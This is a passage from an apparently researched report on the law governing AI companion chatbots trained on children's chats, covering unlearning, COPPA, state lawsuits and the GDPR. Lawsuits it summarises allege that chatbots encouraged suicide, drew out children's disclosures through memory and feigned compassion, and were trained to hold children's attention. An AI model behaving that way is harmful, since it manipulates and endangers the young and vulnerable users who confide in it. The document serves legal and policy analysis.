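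Many of the failures above also require access that the stranger doesn't have. Users of a closed chatbot can't compress its weights or train it further. The company does both, but it can test the exact version it is about to release and repeat the unlearning if the girl's details come back. It also doesn't need a permanent solution if, within a year, it will replace the model with one trained from scratch without her log.

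*FAME* (2025) cites research in which unlearning took less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed for retraining. No company will retrain a leading model because one mother asked, so using an approximate method today may well protect the girl more than an exact one that is never carried out. The company could combine four steps, each covering some of the gaps in the others: erase her log and memory notes, reduce the model's recall of her messages, block the most identifying combinations of details, and leave the log out of the next model's training data.

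This argument is convincing for a closed chatbot and for preventing disclosure, but much weaker for a companion model with open weights. Anyone who downloaded the old version still has it and can compare it with the new one to work out what the company removed. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) demonstrated such attacks on simpler models, even after full retraining, so deleting a child's conversation can reveal that the old version was trained on it.

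## What COPPA requires in the United States

If the 12-year-old's mother lives in the United States, the law most likely to help her is COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the detailed rule that companies must follow.

The FTC (2025) amended the COPPA Rule for the first time since 2013. The changes took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them. The amended rule contains nothing about training AI. The FTC discussed training only in the accompanying explanation, which shows how the agency interprets the rule but doesn't bind courts.

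### Which services and children COPPA covers

COPPA applies to services directed to children under 13 and to any other service whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers evidence such as the service's subject, characters and real audience. The amendments added more examples of such evidence, including marketing plans, reviews and the ages of people who use similar services, according to Data Protection Report (2025), a law firm's blog.

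How much the girl's false birth date matters depends on the kind of service:

| Kind of service | Whom the company must treat as a child | Effect of her false birth date |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed mainly at children | Every user | None |
| Directed to children, but not as its main audience | Users who identify themselves as under 13 | The company can treat her as an adult until it learns otherwise |
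| General audience | Users it actually knows are under 13 | The same, and the company need not ask her age at all |

A service in the middle row must ask about age neutrally, so it can't preselect an adult birth date or encourage children to lie. Some commenters on the draft rule wanted a further check on the ages that users give. The FTC declined to require one because it lacked evidence about the benefits and burdens.

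A companion app for adults and teenagers would probably claim to be a general-audience service. But if it has a section of cartoon princesses aimed mainly at young children, the company must treat everyone who visits that section as a child.

Suppose that on her fourth evening, the girl tells the companion she is really 12. Whether the company then has actual knowledge is unsettled. FTC staff guidance on message boards, written before modern chatbots, suggests that an operator may have actual knowledge if it monitors posts, if a responsible employee sees the child's post, or if someone reports it. If nobody in the organization is aware of the post, the operator may not have actual knowledge.

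Software may be the only reader of a child's messages to a chatbot. The company could argue that Congress required actual knowledge and that no employee knew the child's age. The mother could answer that the company built the software to read every message and act on it. If the app saved "is 12" in its memory notes and then suggested books for 12-year-olds, it would be odd to say the company didn't know the child's age. The mother's case would be stronger still if a classifier had flagged the message and a human reviewer had read it. No court appears to have decided whether a company has actual knowledge of what only its software has read.

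This standard gives companies an incentive not to search their chats for children, because they take on duties towards any they find and may otherwise be able to keep training on the children's conversations. The mother's complaint establishes that the company knows her daughter is a child, but only from the day the company receives it.

### Notice, consent and limits on collection

Once COPPA applies, the company must notify the parent directly and get verifiable parental consent before it collects, uses or discloses the child's personal information. Personal information includes names, photos, voice recordings and other details about the child that the company combines with an identifier. The girl's sentence about harming herself is therefore personal information if the company stores it with her account.

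The notice must explain how the company will use the information. It must also identify any third parties that will receive it, by name or category, and give the purpose. The FTC accepts improving the service as a purpose, so a parent could agree to that phrase without realizing that it means training a model on their child's conversations.

A child clicking a box that says her mother agrees isn't verifiable consent. The company needs a method reasonably designed to show that the person consenting is the parent. The approved ones include:

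- a card or online payment system that notifies the account holder of each transaction, now without an actual charge
- multiple-choice questions that a child of 12 or under in the household couldn't reasonably answer
- a government photo ID matched to a picture of the parent's face, both of which the company must promptly delete
- a text message followed by a further step, such as a confirming text or a phone call

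Only companies that don't disclose children's information may use the text method, because a child can more easily impersonate a parent by text. The FTC rejected a simpler version in which the parent would just reply to one message.

Even with a parent's consent, a company can't make a child disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. This limit could apply to an AI companion that won't continue a role-play until a child names her school. It does less to limit training on her messages, because the company legitimately collects them in order to reply. Common Sense Media wanted the FTC to advise companies to de-identify and aggregate most, if not all, of the children's data they use for machine learning. The FTC left this part of the rule unchanged.

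### What the amendments mean for training

A service must let parents consent to the collection and use of a child's information without also consenting to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The amended rule requires separate parental consent for disclosures that aren't integral. The FTC explained that disclosing a child's information "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" isn't integral, so it requires separate consent.

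The companion company would need the specific agreement of the girl's mother to sell her log to another developer for training. If her mother refused, the company couldn't shut the girl out of the app.

The separate consent rule doesn't apply when the company trains its own model, because this is a use of the information rather than a disclosure. The company still needs ordinary parental consent, based on a notice that describes the use. But the amendments don't entitle the mother to accept the chats and refuse the training, so unless the company offers that choice, she has to accept both or keep her daughter off the app.

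Some arrangements fall between these two. A small companion app may rent its language model from a larger company and send it every message. Sending the messages is integral to the service because the model needs them to produce replies, but letting the larger company train on them afterwards is not. Contractors who label chats are harder to classify. The rule exempts releases to firms that support a service's internal operations, and the FTC didn't explain whether preparing training data counts as support.

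### Retention and deletion

The amended rule also prohibits companies from keeping children's personal information indefinitely. A company must delete the information once it is no longer reasonably needed for the purposes it was collected for. The company must publish a written policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the information, and a time frame for deleting it.

The FTC first proposed to forbid companies from keeping information "for a secondary purpose". An advertising industry group asked whether improving products would count as a secondary purpose. The agency replied that a company may have several purposes, including product improvement, as long as it discloses each one along with a business need and a deletion date. The agency then dropped the phrase because it had caused confusion.

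A company could therefore announce that it keeps children's chats for two years to improve its service. During that time it could train several models on them, if parents had consented and two years was reasonably necessary. After two years it would have to delete the chats, presumably including the copies in its training sets, so it couldn't keep a permanent archive for training future models.

Nobody knows whether the company must also delete the trained model. The company could argue that a model is not a record of a child, especially if tests recover nothing about the child. A parent could answer that the company still keeps the child's information if the model can repeat it. The experiments on memorization support the parent's argument in principle, but the parent would struggle to prove that the model can repeat a particular conversation.

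COPPA also lets parents review the information collected from a child, have it deleted and prevent its further use. Data Protection Report notes that the FTC didn't explain what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training, how the deletion duty applies to training data, or how to treat children's data collected before the amendments. A company that misreads these requirements could face a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, the 2025 maximum.

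### The Alexa case

The closest enforcement case concerned Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In May 2023, the FTC and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of breaking COPPA by keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and by failing to remove transcripts from all its databases when parents asked for deletion. Amazon had defended keeping the recordings partly as a way to improve speech recognition. According to the complaint, the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, because they speak differently from adults.

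Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. It also had to delete inactive child accounts and stop using recordings to improve its products after customers had asked for them to be deleted. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, so the penalty came to about $31 per profile. The settlement didn't require Amazon to destroy models it had already trained, unlike the FTC's earlier orders against the diet app Kurbo and the photo app Everalbum.

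The FTC's case against Amazon shows that the agency doesn't accept better training data as a reason to keep children's recordings forever. The case is less help to the 12-year-old, because Amazon knew from Alexa's child profiles which users were children. Amazon also settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's reading of the law.

The 2025 amendments added an exception for voice recordings. A service can record a child's voice without parental consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the child's request and not for training, and deletes it immediately afterward.

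### The engagement proposal that the FTC dropped

COPPA lets a service collect a child's and a parent's contact details without full consent if it uses them only to respond more than once to the child's specific request. In 2024, the FTC proposed barring companies that rely on this exception from using the details to encourage or prompt children to use a service. It was mainly worried about push notifications and other techniques that keep children online.

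Most commenters opposed the proposal. Industry groups argued that it was vague and would violate free speech rights. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that it conflicted with the law, which allows repeated replies to a child's request. The FTC found some of these objections persuasive and withdrew the proposal, though it remained "deeply concerned" about techniques that prolong children's time online. A nonprofit had also suggested rules for engagement techniques used by AI chatbots, but the FTC adopted no rules on specific techniques.

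Even the original proposal would have done little about training like Chai's, which uses a reward model trained to predict which replies keep users talking. The proposal covered contact details, such as an email address used to bring a child back, but the reward model is trained on the conversations themselves. Under the final rule, a company with proper parental consent can train a chatbot to hold a 10-year-old's attention, although other laws against unfair business practices might still prohibit this.

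### How parents sue without COPPA

COPPA gives parents no right to sue. Only the FTC and other government authorities, including state attorneys general, can enforce it. Families who want to sue therefore rely on state law, such as rules on contracts, privacy and unjust enrichment. In *Jones v. Google* (2022), a case about tracking children on YouTube, the federal appeals court that covers California held that COPPA doesn't block claims under state law over the same conduct.

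A 2023 class action accused OpenAI of training on children's data and depriving the children of its economic value, but it didn't allege any COPPA violation, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

On October 13, 2026, a Hawaii mother filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. The complaint, as described in *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026), alleges that the girl first asked ChatGPT about dinner and homework, then sent selfies because she was worried about acne and asked what weight was normal for her age. Her brother allegedly asked for relationship advice and uploaded photos of himself. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory, follow-up questions and imitation of a user's style encouraged children to reveal more.

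*OpenAI sued over children safety and data use* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also describes a child under 13 who told ChatGPT her age and could keep using it. Her situation is close to the hypothetical girl's, but the lawsuit doesn't depend on whether OpenAI knew.

The lawsuit instead challenges OpenAI's contract with minors, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) explains. OpenAI's terms require a parent's permission for users under 18, but a child can open an account by giving a name, stating an age of at least 13 and clicking "Continue". Under one California statute, a minor's claim that a parent has agreed doesn't count as consent. Another stops minors from making contracts about personal property that isn't in their immediate possession or control. The plaintiffs argue that the terms are therefore void for everyone under 18,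 whatever age they entered. If so, OpenAI had no valid permission to train on their data and can't rely on the clause requiring private arbitration.

The proposed class covers everyone in the United States who accepted the terms as a minor and gave ChatGPT any data from November 2022 onward. The plaintiffs want restitution and either a share of OpenAI or the cash equivalent, in proportion to the number of tokens each child supplied. They compare OpenAI to someone who makes wine from stolen grapes and therefore owes the value of the wine.

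If a company worth $1 trillion had trained on 20 trillion tokens, and one child had supplied 100,000 of them, the child's proportional share of the company's value would be $5,000. The assumptions here are that all of the company's value comes from its training data and that every token is equally valuable, and a court might reject both.

Arntz reports that OpenAI called the lawsuit "misguided" and pointed to its protections for younger users. The plaintiffs admit that no California court has yet applied these laws to an AI company. They must also show that the statute on minors' property covers conversations, which are not obviously property. Their theory has the advantage that it would protect 16-year-olds, whom COPPA does not cover.

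### Kentucky and the other states

States can sue over the same kinds of conduct without waiting for the FTC. On January 8, 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's maker and its two founders in the first state case against a chatbot company. Most of the complaint concerns harm to children. It alleges that the app's characters encouraged suicide and exposed minors to sexual conversations, and that the company misled parents about safety.

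The complaint also alleges that the company unfairly collected and exploited children's data. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* identifies this as a claim under the state's new Consumer Data Protection Act, which applies COPPA's consent rules to children under 13. The act had been in force for eight days when Kentucky sued, so the claim may depend on how the company was handling its stored data in January 2026 rather than on how it collected the data earlier. By then, Character.AI had stopped open-ended chats for declared minors.

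According to figures from the complaint repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company's records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025. More than 2.1 million of these had a declared age under 18, a count that excludes children who claimed to be adults.

Kentucky is seeking civil penalties, a permanent court order and Character.AI's profits from the alleged conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers who defend companies in such cases. According to LegalReader, the company replied that safety was its highest priority and that it had gone much further than the law requires by removing open-ended chats for minors.

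On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that it made false claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states also allege that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. Montana's complaint includes claims under state privacy law. In June, Florida had accused OpenAI of feigning compassion to collect minors' data without parental oversight, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI disputes the eight states' allegations. It replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers, according to Stanciuc's *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026).

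No court has ruled on whether any of these allegations about training data are true.

### Teenagers and vulnerable adults

COPPA covers only children under 13, so a 13-year-old who tells a chatbot that she wants to die has no more rights under it than an adult. Federal law still forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, so the FTC could act if a company promised not to train on teenagers' chats and then did. The FTC would have a weaker case against a company that made no such promise.

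The COPPA 2.0 bill would extend the law to people under 17. Teenagers aged 13 to 16 would consent for themselves rather than through a parent. Versions of the bill would also replace the actual knowledge test with a broader one that includes knowledge "fairly implied" by the circumstances, which might well cover a girl who had told the chatbot her age. The Senate passed a version in 2024, but the House didn't vote on it. Congress was still debating the bill in August 2026, according to *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026), an article from Clym, which sells privacy compliance software. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

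In October 2025, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The ban would reduce new logs from children whom companies can identify, but wouldn't directly settle what companies may do with the logs they already have.

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and children. It ordered Character.AI, Google's parent Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they use or share what they learn from conversations. The answers could reveal much of what outsiders can't otherwise find out about training, but the FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings.

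Some states have gone further. New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, covers everyone under 18. A company needs informed consent to process a minor's data unless the processing is strictly necessary for certain purposes. These include providing the service the minor asked for and internal business operations, but the law excludes research and development from the latter. On a natural reading, a company would need consent to train a new model on a New York 15-year-old's chats, which the teenager could give herself. The law applies only if the company knows that the user is a minor or aims the service mainly at minors, so a false birth date causes the same problem as under COPPA.

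California regulates companion chatbots more directly but focuses on safety. Its 2025 law requires companies to tell users that the chatbot is artificial and to have safeguards against suicide, but it does not restrict training on their conversations. California's general privacy law requires consent before a company sells the data of someone it knows is under 16, but does not cover the company's own use of that data for training. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to disclose in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models.

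For vulnerable adults, the most promising law may be Washington State's My Health My Data Act. It covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future mental health, and people can sue under the state's consumer protection law. A company generally needs consent to process such data beyond what is necessary for the service the person requested. A suicidal man's messages seem to be covered, and training a future model isn't necessary to answer him, so the company would probably need his consent. But a man in crisis can click "I agree" as easily as anyone else. No court appears to have applied the law to chatbot training, and it doesn't help people in most other states.

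### Objections to stricter rules

The most serious objection is that protecting children may require companies to collect more data about everyone. A service can't reliably treat a 12-year-old differently without finding out who is 12, and asking for birth dates doesn't work. Stronger checks involve identity documents or face scans, which adults must provide too. Companies can lose that data. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted, mostly to appeal decisions about their age.

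One company asked the FTC to let it collect children's photos without parental consent in order to estimate their ages. The FTC hadn't proposed such an exception and didn't create one. A child's photo is personal information under COPPA, so a company may need parental consent to run the age check that would show whether it needs consent.

Relying on parental consent can also endanger a child whose parent isn't safe to tell. COPPA gives parents a right to see information collected from their child, so a girl who tells a chatbot about violence at home could be in danger if her father reads the log. Requiring a parent's agreement for teenagers would extend this risk to them. COPPA 2.0 avoids it by letting teenagers consent for themselves, but a lonely 14-year-old can then agree to almost anything.

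Companies object to the cost and to the effect on children's choices. kidSAFE, which certifies children's services, warned the FTC that the new security requirements could push small firms to "turn a blind-eye to children users". The FTC answered that kidSAFE had provided no evidence and that the rule takes a company's size into account. OpenAI has argued that lawsuits and criticism could drive teenagers to chatbots with fewer protections. That is plausible for some teenagers, but it is a better reason to let them use ChatGPT than to train on their conversations.

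A rule that restricts only training also intrudes much less on privacy. To keep children's chats out of a training set, a company can use the age estimates it already has and discard any chats where the user's age is in doubt. An adult mistaken for a child loses nothing and never has to show an ID.

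## What the GDPR requires in Europe

The GDPR protects people of every age in the European Union, so a child is still covered after turning 13, as are adults in crisis. It also binds American companies that offer their services in the EU. It applies both when a company trains its own models on chats and when it discloses them to others. But it contains no rules written for AI, so a developer has to apply general principles to its chat logs and be ready to justify its decisions to a regulator.

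Each country has an authority that enforces the regulation, and together these authorities form the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In September 2024, the Irish authority asked the board how the law applies to AI models, because the national authorities had no common position. The board responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which sets out what authorities should examine and leaves them to judge each company's case. The opinion doesn't analyse the rules on health data, new purposes, impact assessments or data protection by design, all of which matter for the girl's log.

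### The legal basis for training

A company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data, and three of them could plausibly cover training on chats.

Consent requires a clear act of agreement. A training setting that is on by default doesn't meet that standard, so a company that uses one must rely on another legal basis.

A contract with the user covers only the data processing needed to provide the service. The companion app has to process the girl's message to answer her, but it doesn't have to train a later model on that message. National law may also let a child withdraw from the contract.

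That leaves legitimate interests, which Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows as a basis without consent. Developers often rely on it for training, although lawyers have disputed whether they may, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. The EDPB accepts it in principle, but a company has to pass three tests, and failing any one makes the training unlawful.

**The company needs a legitimate aim.** The aim must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. To be lawful, the aim must also comply with laws other than the GDPR, and the European Data Protection Board mentions the AI Act's ban on manipulative practices as one to check. A company that trained its companion chatbot to exploit lonely children's attachment might therefore fail this requirement.

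**The training must be necessary for that aim.** Authorities ask whether it would achieve the aim and whether a less intrusive method would work just as well. They also look at how much personal data the company uses. If a model trained without personal data would achieve the aim, training on personal data isn't necessary.

A developer can show necessity much more easily for training a self-harm classifier on a small set of masked chats than for pretraining a model on every user's complete logs.

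**The user's interests must not outweigh the company's.** The girl's age counts directly here because Article 6(1)(f) says that a person's interests can override the company's "in particular where the data subject is a child". Recital 38, part of the regulation's preamble, explains that children may be less aware of the risks and of their rights. A recital guides interpretation and isn't a separate rule, so her age weighs heavily but doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

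The EDPB also asks authorities to consider how private the data is, how much of it comes from each person, how its use might affect that person, and whether the person could reasonably expect that use. A sentence in the privacy policy doesn't prove that users expect training, and it is especially weak evidence that a 12-year-old who confides in an AI companion over several evenings expects it.

The EU's highest court expressed similar doubts in a 2023 case about Meta. It accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could override the interests of Meta's users, particularly children, given the scale of the data use and the fact that users couldn't reasonably expect it. Meta had been combining data from across its services and other websites for advertising, so the judgment doesn't automatically cover a chatbot company that reuses its own chats. But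 it weakens the case of a company whose only argument is that the girl's log would improve its model.

Nearly every factor in the balancing test favors the girl: her age, the self-harm, the name of her school and the intimacy of the conversation. A 17-year-old's question about fractions, with the name masked, would be a much closer case.

Her false birth date matters less than under COPPA because the GDPR has no "actual knowledge" test. Her interests count as a child's even if the company's database shows the wrong age. The company could reply that it weighed her interests using the information it had. A data protection authority would then probably ask whether the company's age checks were good enough for an app that attracts children.

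A company that would otherwise lose the balancing test can add safeguards. The EDPB's examples include:

- replacing names and email addresses with fake ones
- waiting for a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it
- letting people opt out beforehand without giving a reason
- erasing data on request even when the law doesn't require it
- letting people report that a model has repeated their data, and studying unlearning methods in response

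These count in the company's favor only if they go beyond what the law already requires. The waiting period is meant to give people time to use their rights, though it would also help with age prediction.

### When a parent has to consent

Article 8 applies only when a company relies on consent and offers its service directly to a child. If the child is below the national age limit, the company must get a parent's agreement and make reasonable efforts to check that it came from a parent.

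If the company relies on legitimate interests instead of consent, Article 8 doesn't apply, and it doesn't need a parent's permission. But it must then show under the balancing test that the child's interests and rights don't override its own interests.

The provider of an app for adults can also argue that it doesn't offer its service directly to children. Under European guidance on consent, this argument holds if the provider makes the age limit clear and the app's content and marketing don't contradict it. That wouldn't make a 12-year-old's click valid consent, because consent must also be informed and she is unlikely to understand what training a model involves.

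Under Recital 38, a child shouldn't need a parent's consent for counselling offered directly to children. This partly answers the objection that requiring parental consent endangers children who can't safely tell their parents. A company whose companion app advertises emotional support might try to claim this exception. Even if it succeeded, the exception would cover helping the child, which doesn't require training a model on what she said.

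### Conversations about health or sexuality

Article 9 bans the use of data about someone's health, sex life or sexual orientation unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interests isn't on the list, so a company that passes the balancing test still can't train on the girl's account of her self-harm unless it also qualifies for one of those exceptions.

Explicit consent is the only realistic exception for most chats. Another exception covers information that a person has clearly made public, but a private chat isn't public. The EU's highest court requires a deliberate choice to make the information accessible to the general public, so a shared link that ends up in a search engine probably doesn't qualify if the user didn't understand what ticking a box would do.

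The same court has held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Chat logs fit that description well, because a user may ask about homework and then mention an eating disorder in the same message.

Taken literally, this would make it unlawful to train on ordinary users' chats in bulk without explicit consent. A developer could argue that it isn't trying to learn about anyone's health, but that argument has little support in the wording of Article 9, which doesn't require such an intention. A better argument is that the developer filters out sensitive chats before training, but the filter has to process those chats to find them, so it needs an exception too.

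Article 9 protects vulnerable adults more than any other part of the GDPR because it covers health data regardless of a person's age. A 40-year-old's messages about wanting to die are health data, even though the rules on children don't apply to him.

### New purposes, design and impact assessments

A company must tell users why it collects their data, and it can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. If the company behind the companion app collected the girl's messages only to answer her, it would have to judge whether training is compatible with that purpose. It would have to consider how closely the purposes are linked, in what context it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, what could happen to the person and what safeguards exist. Most of these factors weigh against training on a child's diary-like chat about self-harm. The company would do better to name training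 as a purpose from the start, but it would still need a legal basis and an Article 9 exception.

Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into their products and, by default, to use only the data necessary for each purpose. An "improve the model" setting that is on by default fits poorly with this, especially for a teenager's account. The company would answer that training is one of its purposes and that it needs the data for it, but that claim would again have to pass the necessity test.

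A company must also write an impact assessment before it starts high-risk processing, such as large-scale use of health data. The assessment must describe the processing, the risks and the measures against them. For the companion app, a serious assessment would have to consider children who lie about their age and models that repeat training data. In July 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined Character.AI's maker €158,000, a tiny amount for a company with millions of users, partly because it had prepared its assessment too late. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the authority also criticised the company's privacy notice, its protection of minors and its age checks.

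### Objection and erasure

When a company relies on legitimate interests, anyone can object to the use of their data for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop using that person's data unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. The girl's mother could object on her behalf, and a 12-year-old's self-harm is a very strong personal reason, but the mother would first have to know about the training. An opt-out offered before training, with no reason required, therefore protects people better than the legal minimum.

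The mother can also demand erasure if the company used the data unlawfully, if her objection succeeded, or if the company collected the data with a child's consent. The last ground still applies after the child grows up, so the girl could use it herself at 20.

If the company has unlinked the chats from the mother's account, it may say that it can no longer tell which ones are hers. Article 11 allows this, but the company has to reconsider if she supplies information that identifies the data. She could send screenshots of the conversation, and the company could search its training sets for the same sentences.

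Erasing a stored log is simpler than removing it from a trained model's weights, which is technically hard. Whether a user's rights extend to the model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EDPB rejects a general rule that finished models are anonymous. It reasons that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even though the weights don't look like a record about anyone. Developers would like to treat their models as anonymous, much as Scatter Lab did with Luda's, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information.

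A model built to give out personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice or one designed to answer questions about people in its training data, is never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain it, intentionally or not, by asking the model questions.

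The test covers every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. This includes extraction that succeeds only some of the time, and the test applies to every person in the data. If a model trained on data from 200 million people could reveal private details about one in a million of them, that would be 200 people, and the model wouldn't be anonymous.

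Authorities can expect different levels of testing for different models. Anyone can download an open-weight companion model and attack it as many times as they like, while an internal model may be accessible only to a company's own staff. An output filter makes a leak through ordinary questions less likely, but it may do nothing against someone who has the weights.

The EDPB suggests that authorities examine how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it removed, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how it tested the model against known attacks. Passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. Current methods can recover memorized text well enough that few large models trained on raw chat logs seem likely to qualify as anonymous.

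The GDPR helps the mother most by putting the burden of proof on the company. Under American law, she would struggle to show that a model can repeat her daughter's messages, whereas in Europe the company has to demonstrate that its model is anonymous. If an authority can't confirm this from the company's documents, it can find that the company has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

### If the training was unlawful

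If an authority decides that the company had no legal basis to train on the girl's log, it can fine the company, temporarily restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawfully used part. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB tells authorities to weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. They can also consider whether retraining would fix the problem. One child's log would rarely justify erasing a leading chatbot's model, but a small companion app trained mainly on children's logs would have a weaker case against such an order.

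What happens to continued use of the model depends on who uses it and whether personal data remains inside:

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer keeps using a model that contains personal data | The unlawful training may make the later use unlawful too, depending on the case |
| Another company uses a model that contains personal data | That company must have checked where the model came from |
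| Either uses a model that is truly anonymous | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, and the earlier breach doesn't carry over |

The second row matters for small companion apps built on someone else's model. The EDPB expects the companies behind them to check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The greater the risk to the people in the data, the more thorough the check should be. A developer's declaration under the AI Act that its system complies with data protection law can help, but isn't conclusive. If the company relies on legitimate interests, an authority should also count the original breach against it in the balancing test.

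The third row looks like a loophole, because a developer could train on children's chats unlawfully, make the model anonymous and keep it. The authority can still punish the original training, and it can order the model's erasure. But if it doesn't use these powers, the GDPR offers no remedy for what the model learned, such as how to keep children talking. The GDPR would still apply to new conversations, because they contain personal data.

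### The Replika decision

Italy has taken the most relevant enforcement action so far. In February 2023, its data protection authority issued an emergency order blocking Replika, Luka's companion chatbot. The authority cited possible breaches of five GDPR articles, including those on children's consent and health data, and said that Replika's answers put children at risk.

*Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the final decision of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, sets out Luka's defence. The company said that it offered the service only to adults and relied on its contract with them. It argued that users gave explicit consent by sharing sensitive information spontaneously. That argument is weak for training, because a man who tells his companion that he is depressed has chosen to tell the companion but hasn't explicitly agreed to anything else.

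Luka also described in unusual detail how it used chats to improve its model. It took users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "offensive", their ratings of a conversation as happy, neutral or sad, and short pieces of the surrounding conversation. It said it removed identifiers such as names and phone numbers and shuffled the pieces so that nobody could link them to a person. Short, shuffled pieces are safer than whole logs, but removing names doesn't change what the model learns from users' reactions.

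The authority lifted the block in June 2023 on several conditions, including an age gate and a waiting period to stop children from immediately entering a new birth date. Luka set the wait at 24 hours. It also introduced software that looked for users who said they were under 18 and sent them back to the age gate, where they could presumably enter a false birth date again.

In April 2025, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali fined Luka €5 million. According to the authority's May press release, *AI*, Luka had not identified the legal bases for its processing as of February 2, 2023, and its privacy policy was inadequate. It also had no age checks on that date, at sign-up or during use. The checks it later added were still deficient in several respects.

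EDPB's *AI*, a notice about the case, lists the articles that Luka breached: Articles 5(1)(a) and 6 on lawful processing, Articles 12 and 13 on informing users, Article 5(1)(c) on using no more data than necessary, and Articles 24 and 25(1) on a company's responsibility and data protection by design. The list doesn't include Articles 8 and 9, which the emergency order had mentioned. The fine is therefore a strong warning about age checks, but it offers little guidance on whether a companion company may train on children's chats or health data.

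The authority left training to a separate inquiry, which it announced along with the fine. It asked Luka what data the company had used to develop the model, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised the data or replaced people's identifiers. This inquiry could answer the central question about companion chatbots. Luka has appealed against the fine. No outcome of either the inquiry or the appeal appears to be public.

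### The annulled fine against OpenAI

The Italian authority's largest fine for chatbot training was overturned. The authority had fined OpenAI €15 million after finding, among other things, that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis, ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The authority also faulted OpenAI for not verifying users' ages and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

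A Rome court annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, ruling that the Italian authority no longer had jurisdiction when it imposed the fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with its main or only EU office in one country generally answers to that country's authority for cross-border processing. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish office in February 2024, a few weeks after the Italian authority opened its case and about nine months before it decided the case.

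The Italian authority argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the Irish office existed. The court disagreed, relying on earlier EDPB guidance that a case without a final decision should move to the new lead authority. It saw no legal basis for treating finished breaches differently from continuing ones, and feared that doing so would leave authorities with overlapping cases.

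Because this point decided the case, the court didn't rule on OpenAI's other objections or decide whether it had a legal basis for training or whether its age checks were good enough. The judgment may still matter to Luka. The company told the Italian authority in 2023 that its only EU office was in the Netherlands, and it might make a similar argument in its own appeal.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written just after the annulment, noted that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. The Italian authority could still appeal at that point.

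The same commentary points out that regulators have changed companies' conduct without fines. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. Under pressure from the Irish authority, Meta delayed training on European adults' public posts for almost a year and offered a better way to object. X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train Grok after the authority went to court. These changes are improvements, but they don't settle the legal questions about private chats, and companies can't tell from a negotiated promise what the law allows.

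### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws. The changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are still a proposal.

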